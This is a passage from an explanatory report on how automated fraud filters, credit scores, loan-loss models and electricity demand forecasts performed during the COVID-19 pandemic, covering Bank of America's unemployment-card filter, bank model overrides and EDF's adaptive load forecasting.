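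Legislators also received incomplete figures. The department told them it had disqualified or denied 705,000 claims between the start of the pandemic and June 30, 2021, about a fifth of the at least 3.4 million that the Office found. The department attributed the gap to how it had interpreted the reporting requirement. The gap doesn't measure the algorithm's errors, because these denials had many causes besides the December screening.

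### Bank of America's three-indicator filter

Most Californians on unemployment benefits received the money on a prepaid debit card from Bank of America, which ran similar programmes for 11 other states. Customers could report money stolen from their cards and claim a refund. Until late September 2020, bank staff investigated these reports. They could compare the location of a payment with the customer's home or habits, look at cash-machine footage, or contact the customer.

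Theft reports surged over the summer. On September 28, the bank began running them through a new automated filter with three indicators, which the CFPB order doesn't name. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the customer's account. In a presentation that month, the bank had acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume.

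A rule that needs only one match can make many errors even if each indicator is fairly good. If each of the three indicators wrongly matched 5% of honest reports, independently, the filter would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of them. The filter also gave no degree of confidence, so it treated a report that barely matched one indicator the same as one that clearly matched all three, and no uncertain cases went to a person.

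The bank relied on the filter alone until June 8, 2021. The CFPB found that the bank wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports in that time. The order doesn't give the number of correct rejections, so nobody can calculate the share of matches that were right, as for California. Customers went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank consented to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

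The filter replaced the investigations that would normally have determined whether a payment was fraudulent. This also limited the evidence that could have exposed the filter's errors. A bank that treated the filter's decisions as correct would have recorded thousands of real thefts as genuine payments.

The bank could have tested the filter against its earlier investigations. Around the start of October, it applied the filter to California fraud reports from April to September that staff had already investigated and refunded. The filter rejected more than 11,000 of them, contradicting the investigators' findings, and the bank took the refunds back. Criminals had no doubt fooled the investigators in some cases, but rechecking a few hundred would have shown how often. The bank instead assumed that the filter was right, and until at least December 2021 it restored refunds only for customers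 who asked it to reconsider.

### The signals the bank had

The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, about the filter's errors before using it. On that view, the first warning was the bank's own presentation, before any call or complaint about the filter.

From May to July 2020, before the filter existed, customers waited on the phone for an average of nearly two hours to report a theft. From September to December, the average wait was just over one hour. Because the lines had been so overloaded before the change, a manager who watched only the average wait would have seen an improvement while the filter was rejecting honest reports.

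The bank generally told Californians with frozen accounts to verify their identity with the state unemployment department, which was even busier than the bank. In July, the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week. In August, it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank had met department officials dozens of times over the summer but didn't tell them about the filter before launching it.

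Public complaints appeared within two months, but their cause was unclear. The Republican Caucus' timeline records frozen accounts on November 24, with the bank and the department blaming each other. A fault had stopped the bank from freezing newly flagged accounts between October 4 and December 2, so most of the freezes reported in November either dated from the filter's first week or had another cause. Around December 17, the bank froze most of the accounts flagged during the fault. The timeline gives the same day for California's screening, so an honest claimant who lost access around Christmas could have been caught by either system or both. Some of the bank's agents also wrongly told customers that the state had ordered the freeze.

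The bank meant to freeze every flagged account but failed to do so for two months, which suggests weak monitoring. A daily comparison of flagged and frozen accounts would have revealed the failure at once.

Until March 2021, the bank exempted only a few Californians from verifying through the state. They had to complain of hardship through an elected representative, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the media, and the complaint had to reach the bank's executives. These cases were evidence that the filter was wrong, but the bank treated them as exceptions and kept the rule for almost six months.

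The bank did have a serious fraud problem. CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes widespread identity theft against honest cardholders, as well as false theft reports filed by criminals who had obtained benefit cards and wanted more money. Careful investigation was slow, and a bank that needed more than ten business days had to refund the disputed money provisionally. With thousands of false reports in the queue, the bank risked paying a criminal a second time whenever an investigation ran past that deadline.

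From March 18, 2021, the bank blocked flagged cards instead of freezing the accounts, and lifted the block once a customer verified their identity directly with the bank. This still stopped thieves from spending, but gave honest customers a quicker way back to their money. The filter continued to reject theft reports for almost three more months.

### The penalties and later changes

On July 14, 2022, more than 21 months after the filter began, the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million and ordered it to pay compensation that the agency estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the bank another $125 million the same day. The OCC (2022) also ordered it to improve how it manages complaints across the company.

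The CFPB order bars the bank from rejecting a theft report or freezing a benefit card solely because of an automated filter. Staff or systems must also consider other relevant information, including the bank's own records. The bank also had to assess the risks of another surge in the number of cards. This requirement addresses the shortage of investigators that led the bank to adopt the filter.

In a similar case, U.S. Bank introduced new criteria for freezing unemployment cards in the summer of 2020, and the CFPB found that the bank gave customers no adequate way to verify their identity and regain access quickly. The bank agreed in December 2023 to pay a $15 million penalty and $5.7 million in compensation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early*. The CFPB ended its order against the bank on September 22, 2025.

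The OCC ended its order against Bank of America in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The CFPB's order against the bank appears to have remained in force. A list of orders that the CFPB had ended by July 13, 2026 includes U.S. Bank's but not Bank of America's (Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, 2026, *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB*). Unless the CFPB ends the order early, its ban on decisions by filter alone will last until at least July 2027.

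## Credit scores and loan-loss models

A loan can take years to go bad, whereas a fraudulent payment is usually discovered within weeks or months, so banks rely on models to estimate how risky their borrowers are and how much the banks will lose. In 2020, consumer credit scores rose to record levels during a deep recession, while loan-loss models forecast a wave of defaults that mostly never came. Banks' accounts and supervisors' reviews document the loan-loss forecasts fairly well, but it is much less clear whether the higher credit scores were wrong.

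### What goes into a credit score

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their debts. The best-known US score comes from the company FICO and runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores for safer borrowers. FICO calculates it from a person's credit report, which lists their debts, how much of their credit limits they are using, and whether they have paid on time. The calculation does not use income or employment, so someone who loses a job keeps the same score until they miss a payment or run up more debt.

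In 2020, government policy weakened the link between losing a job and having a bad credit report. Stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits replaced much of people's lost pay, so many could still pay their bills. Many others could pause their payments. According to the CFPB's *CARES Act FAQs* (2022), anyone with a federally backed mortgage could do so by asking and attesting to financial hardship caused by the pandemic. The government automatically paused payments on federally held student loans until September 30, 2020, and later extended that pause into 2023. Federal and state agencies encouraged other lenders to make similar arrangements.

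The CARES Act, the main US relief law of March 2020, also changed what lenders reported. Its rule on "accommodations" such as payment holidays applied from January 31, 2020, according to CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, a page from the credit bureaus' trade association. If a borrower was up to date before the accommodation and kept to its terms, the lender had to keep reporting the loan as current. Financial Services Perspectives' *Credit Reporting During the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2020) explains that even after a payment holiday ended, the lender could not report the account as late because of the months it covered. It was less clear whether lenders could add a comment noting the accommodation, so another lender reading the report could not count on finding one.

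The rule did nothing for borrowers who stopped paying without an agreement. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the industry's own guidelines recommend a special code for people affected by a disaster (NCLC, 2022). The code stops VantageScore, a rival to FICO's score, from counting negative information, but the Act did not require lenders to use the code.

### Why a clean record became weaker evidence

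Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers with clean records, and its model predicts 20 defaults within a year because 2% of such borrowers normally default. Fifty of the borrowers lose their jobs and pause their payments for a year. Those 50 can't default during the pause, and the other 950 produce 19 defaults, so the model's prediction looks almost perfect.

When the pause ends, the 50 still have clean records, so the model predicts that one of them will default over the next year. If 20 do, the model has badly underestimated their risk. The lender's earlier check did not reveal this because the payment holiday had changed both the input (a clean record) and the outcome data (recorded defaults) that the check compared. This is concept drift with an unusually long label delay, because the lender could not observe the true outcomes until the holiday ended.

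The figure of 20 is made up, and the real number depended on how many people found work before their payments resumed. Some borrowers probably paused as a precaution, since a mortgage holiday required only a statement of hardship. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, similarly advised that payment deferrals were not necessarily good indicators of higher credit risk or default, according to JD Supra's *Banking and Finance Regulatory News*.

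Reporting every missed payment as usual could have caused the opposite error, lowering the scores of millions of people who would soon be paying again. A payment missed in April 2020 was probably weaker evidence of an unreliable borrower than one missed in 2019, because the lockdown had stopped many reliable people from working.

### Record scores in a recession

The table shows the average US score. The first four figures come from CardRates' *Average Credit Score in America* and the last from FICO.

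| Month | Average FICO score |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | 706 |
| April 2020 | 708 |
| October 2020 | 713 |
| April 2021 | 716 |
| April 2022 | 716 |

*Credit Trends*, which uses data from the credit bureau Experian, gives slightly different averages of 703 for 2019 and 710 for 2020. Experian called that seven-point rise "unusually high", as the average had gained about one point a year over the previous decade. CardRates figures suggest a faster trend, from 690 in October 2013 to 706 six years later, or nearly three points a year. The eight-point rise in the year to April 2021 was unusual compared with either trend.

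People with low scores gained the most. Those who scored between 550 and 599 in April 2020 rose from an average of 575 to 596 in a year, while the scores of those between 750 and 799 barely changed, according to FICO's *Reduced Revolving Debt*. Low scorers tend to improve in any year, because many of them have recently had financial trouble. In the year before the pandemic, people in that band gained about seven points, FICO reports, which suggests that the pandemic accounted for about 14 of the 21 points.

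FICO attributes the rise in average scores mainly to people paying down their card balances because they were spending less and saving more. Leonhardt (2021), in *Americans’ credit scores hit another high point amid the pandemic*, also cites payment holidays, stimulus money and the quick economic recovery. The averages don't separate borrowers who became safer from those who may not have. Someone who has paid off a credit card is a safer borrower, at least for now, but someone whose score rose because old late payments lost weight over time, while a payment holiday kept new ones off the report, may be no safer.

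A lender with a fixed cut-off of 600 would have accepted more of these borrowers, just as Penn's fixed 10% cut-off flagged fewer patients when their scores fell.

If payment holidays had hidden very many failing borrowers, average scores should have dropped once the holidays ended. FICO found that missed payments and consumer debt did rise in the following year, but the average stayed at 716. The 550–599 band gained seven points, the same gain as before the pandemic. This is reasonable evidence against a huge hidden group, but it can't rule out a smaller one, because an average over all consumers barely moves when a few million get into trouble, and student-loan payments had still not resumed in 2022. Proving that the scores were wrong would require comparing default rates at the same score before and after 2020.

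### How banks forecast loan losses

Banks set aside money, called a provision, for loans they expect to go bad. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard that took effect in 2018, they must do this before borrowers default. A typical model multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Loss given default is the share of the debt the bank fails to recover, for example after repossessing and selling a house. Exposure is the amount the borrower owes when they default. The probability of default depends partly on forecasts of unemployment and other economic conditions, so a recession can raise it before anyone misses a payment. Banks usually run several economic scenarios and average the results, weighting each scenario by its likelihood.

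In an invented example, a bank has $100 million of loans, a loss given default of 50%, and a default rate of 2%. Its expected loss is:

0.02 × 0.50 × $100 million = $1 million

The bank built its model on years when unemployment stayed between 4% and 8%, and each extra point of unemployment was associated with a default rate 0.4 percentage points higher. Unemployment now jumps from 4% to 14%. The model extends the same straight line and raises the predicted default rate by four points to 6%, which means a loss of $3 million.

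But the government is paying people who have lost work, and lenders are granting payment holidays. Only 1.5% of the loans default, and the bank loses $0.75 million, a quarter of the forecast. The 6% forecast looks as precise as the original 2%, although the bank has no data from periods of 14% unemployment.

US unemployment passed 14% in April 2020, higher than in any earlier month since the official series began in 1948, so models trained on that series received an input outside the range of their training data. Government support also changed the link between unemployment and default, so covariate shift and concept drift occurred together. Adding this support as an input would have been hard, since earlier recessions had no support on that scale for a model to learn from.

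### How banks overrode the models

The best evidence on what banks did comes from the UK. *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting* (Saporta, 2021) gives the PRA's findings from auditors' reports on large banks. When staff thought a model's output was implausible, they used their judgement to change it, which the PRA calls a post-model adjustment. The average direction of these adjustments reversed within a year.

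| | June 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on modelled losses | About −9% | About +21% |
| Range across banks | Below −30% to +73% | +7% to +78% |
| Main reason | Support would prevent some of the defaults the models predicted | Past support had kept missed payments and borrowing artificially low |

In June 2020, banks mostly thought their models overestimated loan losses. By June 2021, the economic outlook had improved and few borrowers were behind on payments, so the models predicted losses that Saporta calls "implausibly low", and banks then raised the estimates.

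An override is a judgement and doesn't prove that the model was wrong. In June 2020 the banks disagreed on the direction, and at least one raised its modelled losses by 73%. The average cut of 9% was also small. In the invented example, it would lower the forecast from $3 million to $2.73 million, still more than three times the actual loss. Saporta doesn't compare the banks' forecasts with their eventual losses, so readers can't tell from the letter how much of the error the overrides removed.

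Retraining a model on data from 2020 could make it underestimate losses in a recession without the same support, because the data combined mass unemployment with few defaults. Some banks delayed retraining to keep the pandemic data out, but this left them with a backlog of models built on data several years old. Saporta also found that few banks had worked out which problems came from temporary distortions in the data and which came from permanent weaknesses in their models.

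Some weaknesses had little to do with government support. Many models did not distinguish the business sectors that the pandemic hit hardest from the rest, so staff had to review those sectors by hand. Estimates of loss given default were mostly based on data from good economic years. Lockdowns also delayed property valuations. Some banks added time to account for bans on repossession, but only one was noted as allowing for more lenient repayment terms once support ended.

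Scenario weights are these models' closest equivalent to a measure of confidence, and people choose them. In June 2021, the weight on the most severe scenario ranged from 2% at one bank to 30% at another. Giving that scenario full weight would have raised reported losses by an average of 68% (range 3% to 251%). Some banks had increased the weight on bad scenarios late in the process, and Saporta saw no clear sign that solid analysis supported the change. These differences make it hard to treat a bank's weights as a sign that its model faced unfamiliar conditions.

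### When the losses did not come

US bank profits fell 36.5% in 2020, mainly because of the money banks set aside for bad loans in the first half of the year, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2021), which insures US bank deposits. The FDIC also reports that banks' total reserves for bad loans rose from 1.18% of their lending in late 2019 to 2.24% in the third quarter of 2020, then fell to 1.69% a year later.

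In 2021 banks began releasing money they had set aside for loan losses. The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2021* reports that annual provisions fell by $163.3 billion, or 123.4%. This implies that banks set aside about $132 billion in 2020 and released a net $31 billion in 2021, which counted as profit. International Business Times reported that they released the money because the losses they had feared were not appearing. The releases had stopped by early 2022. According to the FDIC, provisions were $5.2 billion in the first quarter, compared with minus $14.5 billion a year before, though only one in four banks reported an increase.

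These figures combine model outputs with human judgement, so they can't show how wrong the models alone were. Many large US banks also switched in January 2020 to a new accounting standard that required them to provide for losses over a loan's whole life. The switch would have raised their reserves even without a pandemic.

The releases suggest that banks' final loss forecasts were too high. We can't tell from the accounts whether the models would have been right without government support. A forecast made in March 2020 could not have included relief that Congress had not yet passed.

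### The Bank of England's survey

The most widely cited figure on bank models in the pandemic comes from a Bank of England survey from August 2020. Bholat and colleagues report that the survey was voluntary and that the Bank sent the questions through supervisors at the Prudential Regulation Authority. The 32 respondents were 17 UK banks, nine foreign banks with UK operations, and six insurers. The researchers excluded the insurers because there were too few to represent their industry. The 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets.

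One question was about the opportunities and challenges the pandemic had created for banks' existing machine-learning and data-science applications. Model performance was one item in a list that also covered funding, staffing and data supply. Nine of the 26 banks (about 35%) reported a negative impact on model performance.

The survey doesn't measure how much worse the models became. Banks could describe an effect only as small or large, and Bholat and colleagues state that the numbers don't show its extent or what it meant for a bank's finances. Banks also didn't have to specify which models had got worse, so the nine banks may have had credit, fraud or marketing models in mind. They didn't have to explain how they knew, so a bank that had measured a fall in accuracy would have given the same answer as one that merely expected a fall.

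In August 2020, payment holidays were still keeping many potential defaults out of the data. Some of the other 17 banks may have reported no harm because their credit models had not yet been properly tested.

About 35% of banks also said the pandemic had made them more willing to take risks on machine-learning projects, and none thought the technology had become less important. The results don't show whether these were the same banks that reported worse performance. The Bank of England's follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), concluded that banks needed to monitor models more continuously because testing them at fixed points was not enough.

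Under the UK's Bounce Back Loan scheme, lenders made emergency loans to businesses without assessing whether applicants could repay, and the government guaranteed 100% of each loan. The scheme had received more than 1.6 million applications by October 2020. Banks later used machine learning to look for the riskier loans among those they had made.

### Which signals moved first

The signals for credit models moved at very different speeds, and the slower ones were falsely reassuring.

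| Signal | When a bank could see it | What it suggested in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic inputs | Within weeks | Conditions outside the model's data |
| Payment holidays | Within weeks | Many borrowers had stopped paying, for mixed reasons |
| Modelled losses | At the next model run | A sharp rise in defaults |
| Credit scores | Within months | Borrowers were slightly safer |
| Recorded defaults | After months, or when holidays ended | Few problems |
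| Tests against past outcomes | Later still | Some decline in performance |

The PRA and banks acted before the outcome data were informative. According to JD Supra, the PRA wrote to banks in March 2020 about the risks in loan-loss models and the need to adjust their results. Banks had made large overrides by June. Saporta found that routine monitoring detected some of the decline in model performance in 2020 but missed its full scale, partly because it relied on default data, which came later. Some banks also postponed independent reviews of their models so that staff could work on the overrides.

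Saporta found that one bank had used a much simpler check to try to work out which of its models had passed their "breaking point". It compared the economic scenarios it was then using with the range used to calibrate each model, and each model's output with historical loss rates. In the invented example, the bank could have noticed, without any new outcomes, that 14% unemployment lies outside the calibration range of 4% to 8%.

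The check shows that a model is extrapolating, but not whether its answer is too high or too low. It could also have missed the problem of 2021, when the economic outlook improved and the models became too optimistic, because an economic forecast can return to the normal range while the repayment data remain distorted.

### What supervisors expect now

The PRA has since recommended this check. Bailey (2025), in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, asks large UK banks to monitor "operating boundaries", the range of economic conditions in which they expect a model to work reliably. The better banks set boundaries for every new model, regularly check whether current and forecast conditions fall inside them, and test how the model responds to inputs outside the range of its historical data. Some banks had no such process and no plans to introduce one.

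Bailey also wants banks to track model performance separately for different groups of borrowers, and to measure it both before and after overrides, because a well-judged override can make a poor model look accurate. Auditors expected banks to need several more years to fully meet the PRA's 2023 principles on model risk. A bank also has to wait for loans to go bad before it can test a new model properly.

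Euro-area supervisors have also examined overrides. The European Central Bank's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) covers the bank's second review of the subject. According to Banco de España, Spain's central bank, the review looked at whether provisions covered certain risks and how banks calculated and governed their adjustments.

On April 17, 2026, the three main US federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk with looser guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes sound monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. A model that falls short may need an override, an adjustment or a rebuild. The guidance sets no specific test for economic inputs outside a model's past range. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely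 for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Its definition of a model also excludes simple rule-based systems with no statistical theory behind them, so it might not cover a filter like Bank of America's. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

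In November 2026 the OCC added a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, but the April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic (OCC, 2026), which would include most conventional credit scores and loan-loss models. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework suggests monitoring newer systems for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as for average performance, but creates no new requirements for banks.

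## Electricity demand forecasts during lockdown

Grid operators, which keep a region's electricity supply matched to its use, can check a demand (or "load") forecast the next day, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan-loss forecast was right. When lockdowns began in March 2020, forecasters could therefore see their models' errors almost at once. One French model's average error rose from 1.4% to 4.8% in the first month. Forecasters corrected such models by hand, and researchers later showed that a model that adjusted daily to its own mistakes could have avoided nearly half of this error. It did best when a person supplied the date of the change in demand.

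### What goes into a forecast

Grid operators decide a day ahead which power stations to have ready, so they need a demand forecast for each hour or half hour of the next day. These forecasts are based mainly on the calendar, the weather and recent demand. To forecast a Monday in March, for example, forecasters look at earlier March Mondays with similar weather, according to *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), ISO New England's interview with its forecasting manager.

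Forecast errors in either direction cost money. If the forecast is too low, the grid operator has to find extra power stations at short notice, and at worst risks power cuts. If it is too high, the operator has to pay stations that it kept ready but didn't need, and it spreads that cost across its region, as J.T. Smith of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, explained in Tomich's *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (2020).

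During lockdown, the calendar became a poor predictor of electricity demand. With offices and schools closed, weekday demand in France and Italy resembled Saturday demand. New England's forecasters compared the pattern to a snow day, with a slower rise in the morning and more use in the afternoon. A Tuesday in late March could have the same calendar and weather inputs as a Tuesday before lockdown but a much lower load, which is an example of concept drift.

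The drop in demand varied by hour and place. Alonge (2020), in *Impacts of COVID-19 on NYISO Demand*, compared New York State's load with what the operator would have expected without the pandemic. On weekdays in the week of March 30, statewide load was 12.6% lower at 7 a.m. but 1.0% lower at midnight. In New York City, which has many offices, it was 17.8% lower at 8 a.m. Cutting every hour's forecast by the same percentage would have left large errors in the morning.

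The effect of weather on demand also changed. California's grid operator saw lower load than expected on most spring days, but on hot days the evening peak hardly fell, according to CAISO's *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020).

### The French model

The most detailed study is by three researchers at EDF, France's main electricity provider. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started from the kind of model EDF relies on, a generalized additive model. It adds up separate effects, some of which are curves instead of straight lines:

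load = day-of-week effect + a × yesterday's load + b × last week's load + f₁(long-term trend) + f₂(time of year) + f₃(temperature) + … + noise

The researchers built 48 of these models, one for each half hour of the day, and trained them on data from January 2012 to August 2019. The multiplier a depends on the day of the week.

The model takes the previous day's load as an input, so its forecasts partly adjusted to the drop. But it had also learned how load normally changes from one day to the next. For Mondays it forecast a large rise from Sunday, because businesses usually reopen. In lockdown most of them stayed shut, so the forecast was too high again. When the researchers let the coefficients adjust to lockdown data, the multipliers for working days fell, with Monday's falling the most. Saturday's multiplier rose, because load no longer dropped much between Friday and Saturday.

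EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand in the first weeks of lockdown. Obst and colleagues don't say when they started.

### Learning from each day's error

The study's main remedy was a Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for tracking a quantity that changes over time. It keeps the shape of each effect in the old model but multiplies the effect by a coefficient, which it revises after every observation. The full version has ten coefficients. With only one, θ, the steps are:

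forecast = θ × f

gain = P × f / (f² × P + σ²)

new θ = θ + gain × (actual load − forecast)

new P = P − (f × P)² / (f² × P + σ²) + Q

f is the old model's output, P is the variance of the filter's estimate of θ, and σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise in load. Q is extra variance added at each step in case θ is drifting. The gain sets how far one error moves the estimate of θ, and it is larger when the estimate is uncertain and smaller when load is noisy.

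In an invented example, the old model's output for 8 a.m. is 50 gigawatts (GW). The filter starts with θ = 1, P = 0.0004, σ² = 1 and Q = 0, so it forecasts 50. The actual load is 44, an error of −6. Then:

gain = 0.0004 × 50 / (2,500 × 0.0004 + 1) = 0.02 / 2 = 0.01

new θ = 1 + 0.01 × (−6) = 0.94

new P = 0.0004 − 0.02² / 2 = 0.0002

If the old model's output is 50 GW again the next morning, the filter forecasts 0.94 × 50 = 47 GW, so one observation has removed half of the error. But after years of steady data, P would be far smaller than 0.0004, and θ would barely move.

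Obst and colleagues ran into this problem and marked a break on March 16 by resetting the filter's uncertainty to a high value. In the example, raising P to 0.004 before the first lockdown morning would have given a gain of 0.018 and a second-day forecast of about 44.5 GW, compared with the actual 44 GW.

The table shows the average error as a percentage of load for some of the methods they tried.

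| Method | September 1, 2019 to March 15, 2020 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, Q above 0 | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, Q above 0, with a break | n/a | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fixed model plus changes seen in Italy | n/a | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Fixed model, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
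| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Without a break or any allowance for drift, the filter barely helped in the first month. Allowing for drift cut the fixed model's error by about a quarter, and adding the break brought the total reduction to 43%. Much of the gain therefore came from a date that people chose with hindsight. France's lockdown officially began at midday on March 17, but the researchers set the break at March 16 because behaviour had already changed by then.

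### Borrowing from Italy

Even a good filter needs some lockdown data before it can adjust. Italy locked down on March 9, a week before the French break date, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to anticipate the change in France. They built a similar model for Italy, measured how its coefficients changed up to March 15, scaled those changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption, and added them to the French model's coefficients.

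The Italian adjustment worked well at first. On March 16 and 17 its root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1,984 megawatts (MW), compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed model and 2,674 MW for the filter with a break. Within weeks the adjustment was making the forecasts worse, because electricity demand recovered faster in Italy than in France.

A combination of 12 forecasts had the lowest error in the first month. It gave more weight to forecasts that had recently been accurate. One of the 12 treated every day as a Saturday. That forecast was the worst in the table alone, but it was usually too low when the others were too high, so including it cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

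These results probably overstate a little how accurate the methods would have been in real use. The researchers used measured temperatures, whereas a real forecaster would have had only a weather forecast, and they designed the tests after seeing how lockdown changed load. The second problem affects the Italian adjustment less, because it needed no French lockdown data and EDF could in principle have calculated it on March 15.

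### A competition on later data

A forecasting competition tested adaptive methods without letting teams see the outcomes first. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams forecast one city's hourly load for 30 days in early 2021. Each day the teams received load data up to 8 a.m. and forecast the whole of the next day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. Of the 37 teams that entered the evaluation period, 20 finished.

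The organisers' benchmark repeated the load from the most recent complete day of the same type. It had no weather input and no training, but it was hard to beat because it never used data from before the pandemic. Only nine teams clearly beat it. The top five had errors 20% to 30% lower than the benchmark, and all the leading teams used load from recent days.

Two of the EDF researchers won the IEEE DataPort competition with an average error of 10,844 kilowatts, against 11,849 for the runner-up, according to the leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*. They again used a filter to adapt standard models, and their final version used a new algorithm to adapt the filter's variances (de Vilmarest and Goude, *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, 2021). That could reduce the need for someone to mark a break by hand. Ziel, who came third, combined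 many forecasts and kept updating their weights (*Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting in IEEE DataPort Competition*, 2022).

Because the teams had most of a year of pandemic data to train on, the competition doesn't show how their methods would cope with a new shock. Farrokhabadi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the methods would withstand one or work in other places. Later French lockdowns didn't really test forecasting methods either. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* treats the second and third as normal periods because consumption changed strongly only in the first.

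### What grid operators reported at the time

New England's grid operator published the clearest error figures. Chadalavada's *NEPOOL Participants Committee Report* (2020), dated April 2, lists an average forecast error of 1.57% for January, 1.54% for February and 2.55% for March, against a goal of 1.80%. The March figure includes both normal and lockdown days. If it covers the month up to March 25, like most of the report, and errors stayed at February's level until March 15, the error over the next ten days would have averaged about 4%, not far below the French model's.

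The same report compares one model's unadjusted output with actual load, and the two match well until around March 15. By March 31, New England's forecasters were estimating what load would have been without the pandemic and adjusting that estimate for what they had seen in recent days and weeks. The operator doesn't give the date of the first adjustment. It decided to train its models on load data from the outbreak, but warned that load afterwards would probably differ again.

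PJM, which runs the grid in 13 Midwest and Mid-Atlantic states and Washington, D.C., would normally have expected demand of about 100,000 MW on Monday, March 16. Demand was about 95,500 MW, according to Daily Energy Insider's *PJM Interconnection adapts to new normal during COVID-19 crisis*. Over the next three days, the morning peak came one to two hours later than PJM's models typically predicted, S&P Global reported. Invenia's *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020) found unusually large forecast errors at PJM, MISO and New York's operator in late March and April. The errors were worst at 6 a.m., when the forecasts included demand from people getting up for work.

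The time to recovery is harder to establish. MISO was "gradually improving" its forecasts by April 3, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Deepens Insights into Pandemic Impact* (2020), but Smith was still describing over-forecasting in mid-April. On April 13, New York's operator listed updates to its day-ahead forecasting system as a next step. By late June it was comparing its production model with a separate "COVID model" (Alonge and Edelson, *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, 2020). PJM's average hourly error was low, at 1.54%, in March 2021 (Chen, *System Operations Report*, 2021), but it had probably fallen well before then.

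Great Britain did better, at least from April. National Grid ESO's *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020) gives an average day-ahead error of 598 MW for April, below the benchmark of 654 MW, and credits the operator's preparations. National Grid ESO reported an error of 535 MW for May, against a benchmark of 546 MW. The April figure leaves out the first nine days of lockdown, which began on March 23. A benchmark in megawatts is also easier to meet when demand is lower.

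Balancing the British system still cost the operator £122 million in April and £161 million in May, well above the benchmarks of £67 million and £48.4 million. National Grid ESO attributes the extra cost mainly to the difficulty of running a grid with very low demand. A perfect forecast would not have avoided most of it, so these sums are a poor measure of what the models' errors cost.

### What a short label delay bought

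In the French study, the fixed model's typical error was 1,085 MW before lockdown and 3,005 MW on March 16 and 17. Anyone plotting the daily error would probably have seen the change on the first or second day. A chart of Michigan's sepsis alerts would have taken a week or two to show a change, and Penn's outcomes took six months to observe. Forecast error was also a far less ambiguous signal than a rise in alerts, because it directly measures the difference between the forecast and the actual load.

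Load forecasts have two other advantages. Every forecast can later be checked against actual demand, whereas a bank never learns whether a payment it declined was genuine. Forecasters can also correct an error without knowing its cause. PJM's Chris Pilong told Tomich that his team could see only the net effect of people moving from offices to homes. The team could lower its next forecast using that net effect alone.

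Getting actual demand figures quickly can't prevent the first errors, however. Under the competition's timetable, a team would issue Tuesday's forecast at 8 a.m. on Monday. If lockdown began on Monday morning, the forecasts for Monday and Tuesday would be out before the data showed much of its effect, and Wednesday's would be the first to benefit from the new data. Operators can revise a forecast during the day, as New England's grid operator does, but by then they have already committed some power stations to run.

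Each new change in behaviour restarts the delay. Smith complained that whenever MISO learned the new normal, something else changed. He also worried that forecasts would be too low once businesses reopened, which is more dangerous for a grid than forecasts that are too high. Loan-loss models also erred in both directions, but banks needed a year to see the reversal.

None of the operators' accounts mentions an automatic alarm that prompted the first correction. Control room staff almost certainly knew that schools and offices were closing before they saw the forecast errors. The errors then let them see how much the closures affected demand, and because they compare forecasts with load all day, they had little need for software to point the errors out. California's operator did find that its model's errors were outside their normal range after correcting for the weather, but it used this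 to measure the effect of the stay-at-home order, not to detect a problem.

### Whether the models knew they were unsure

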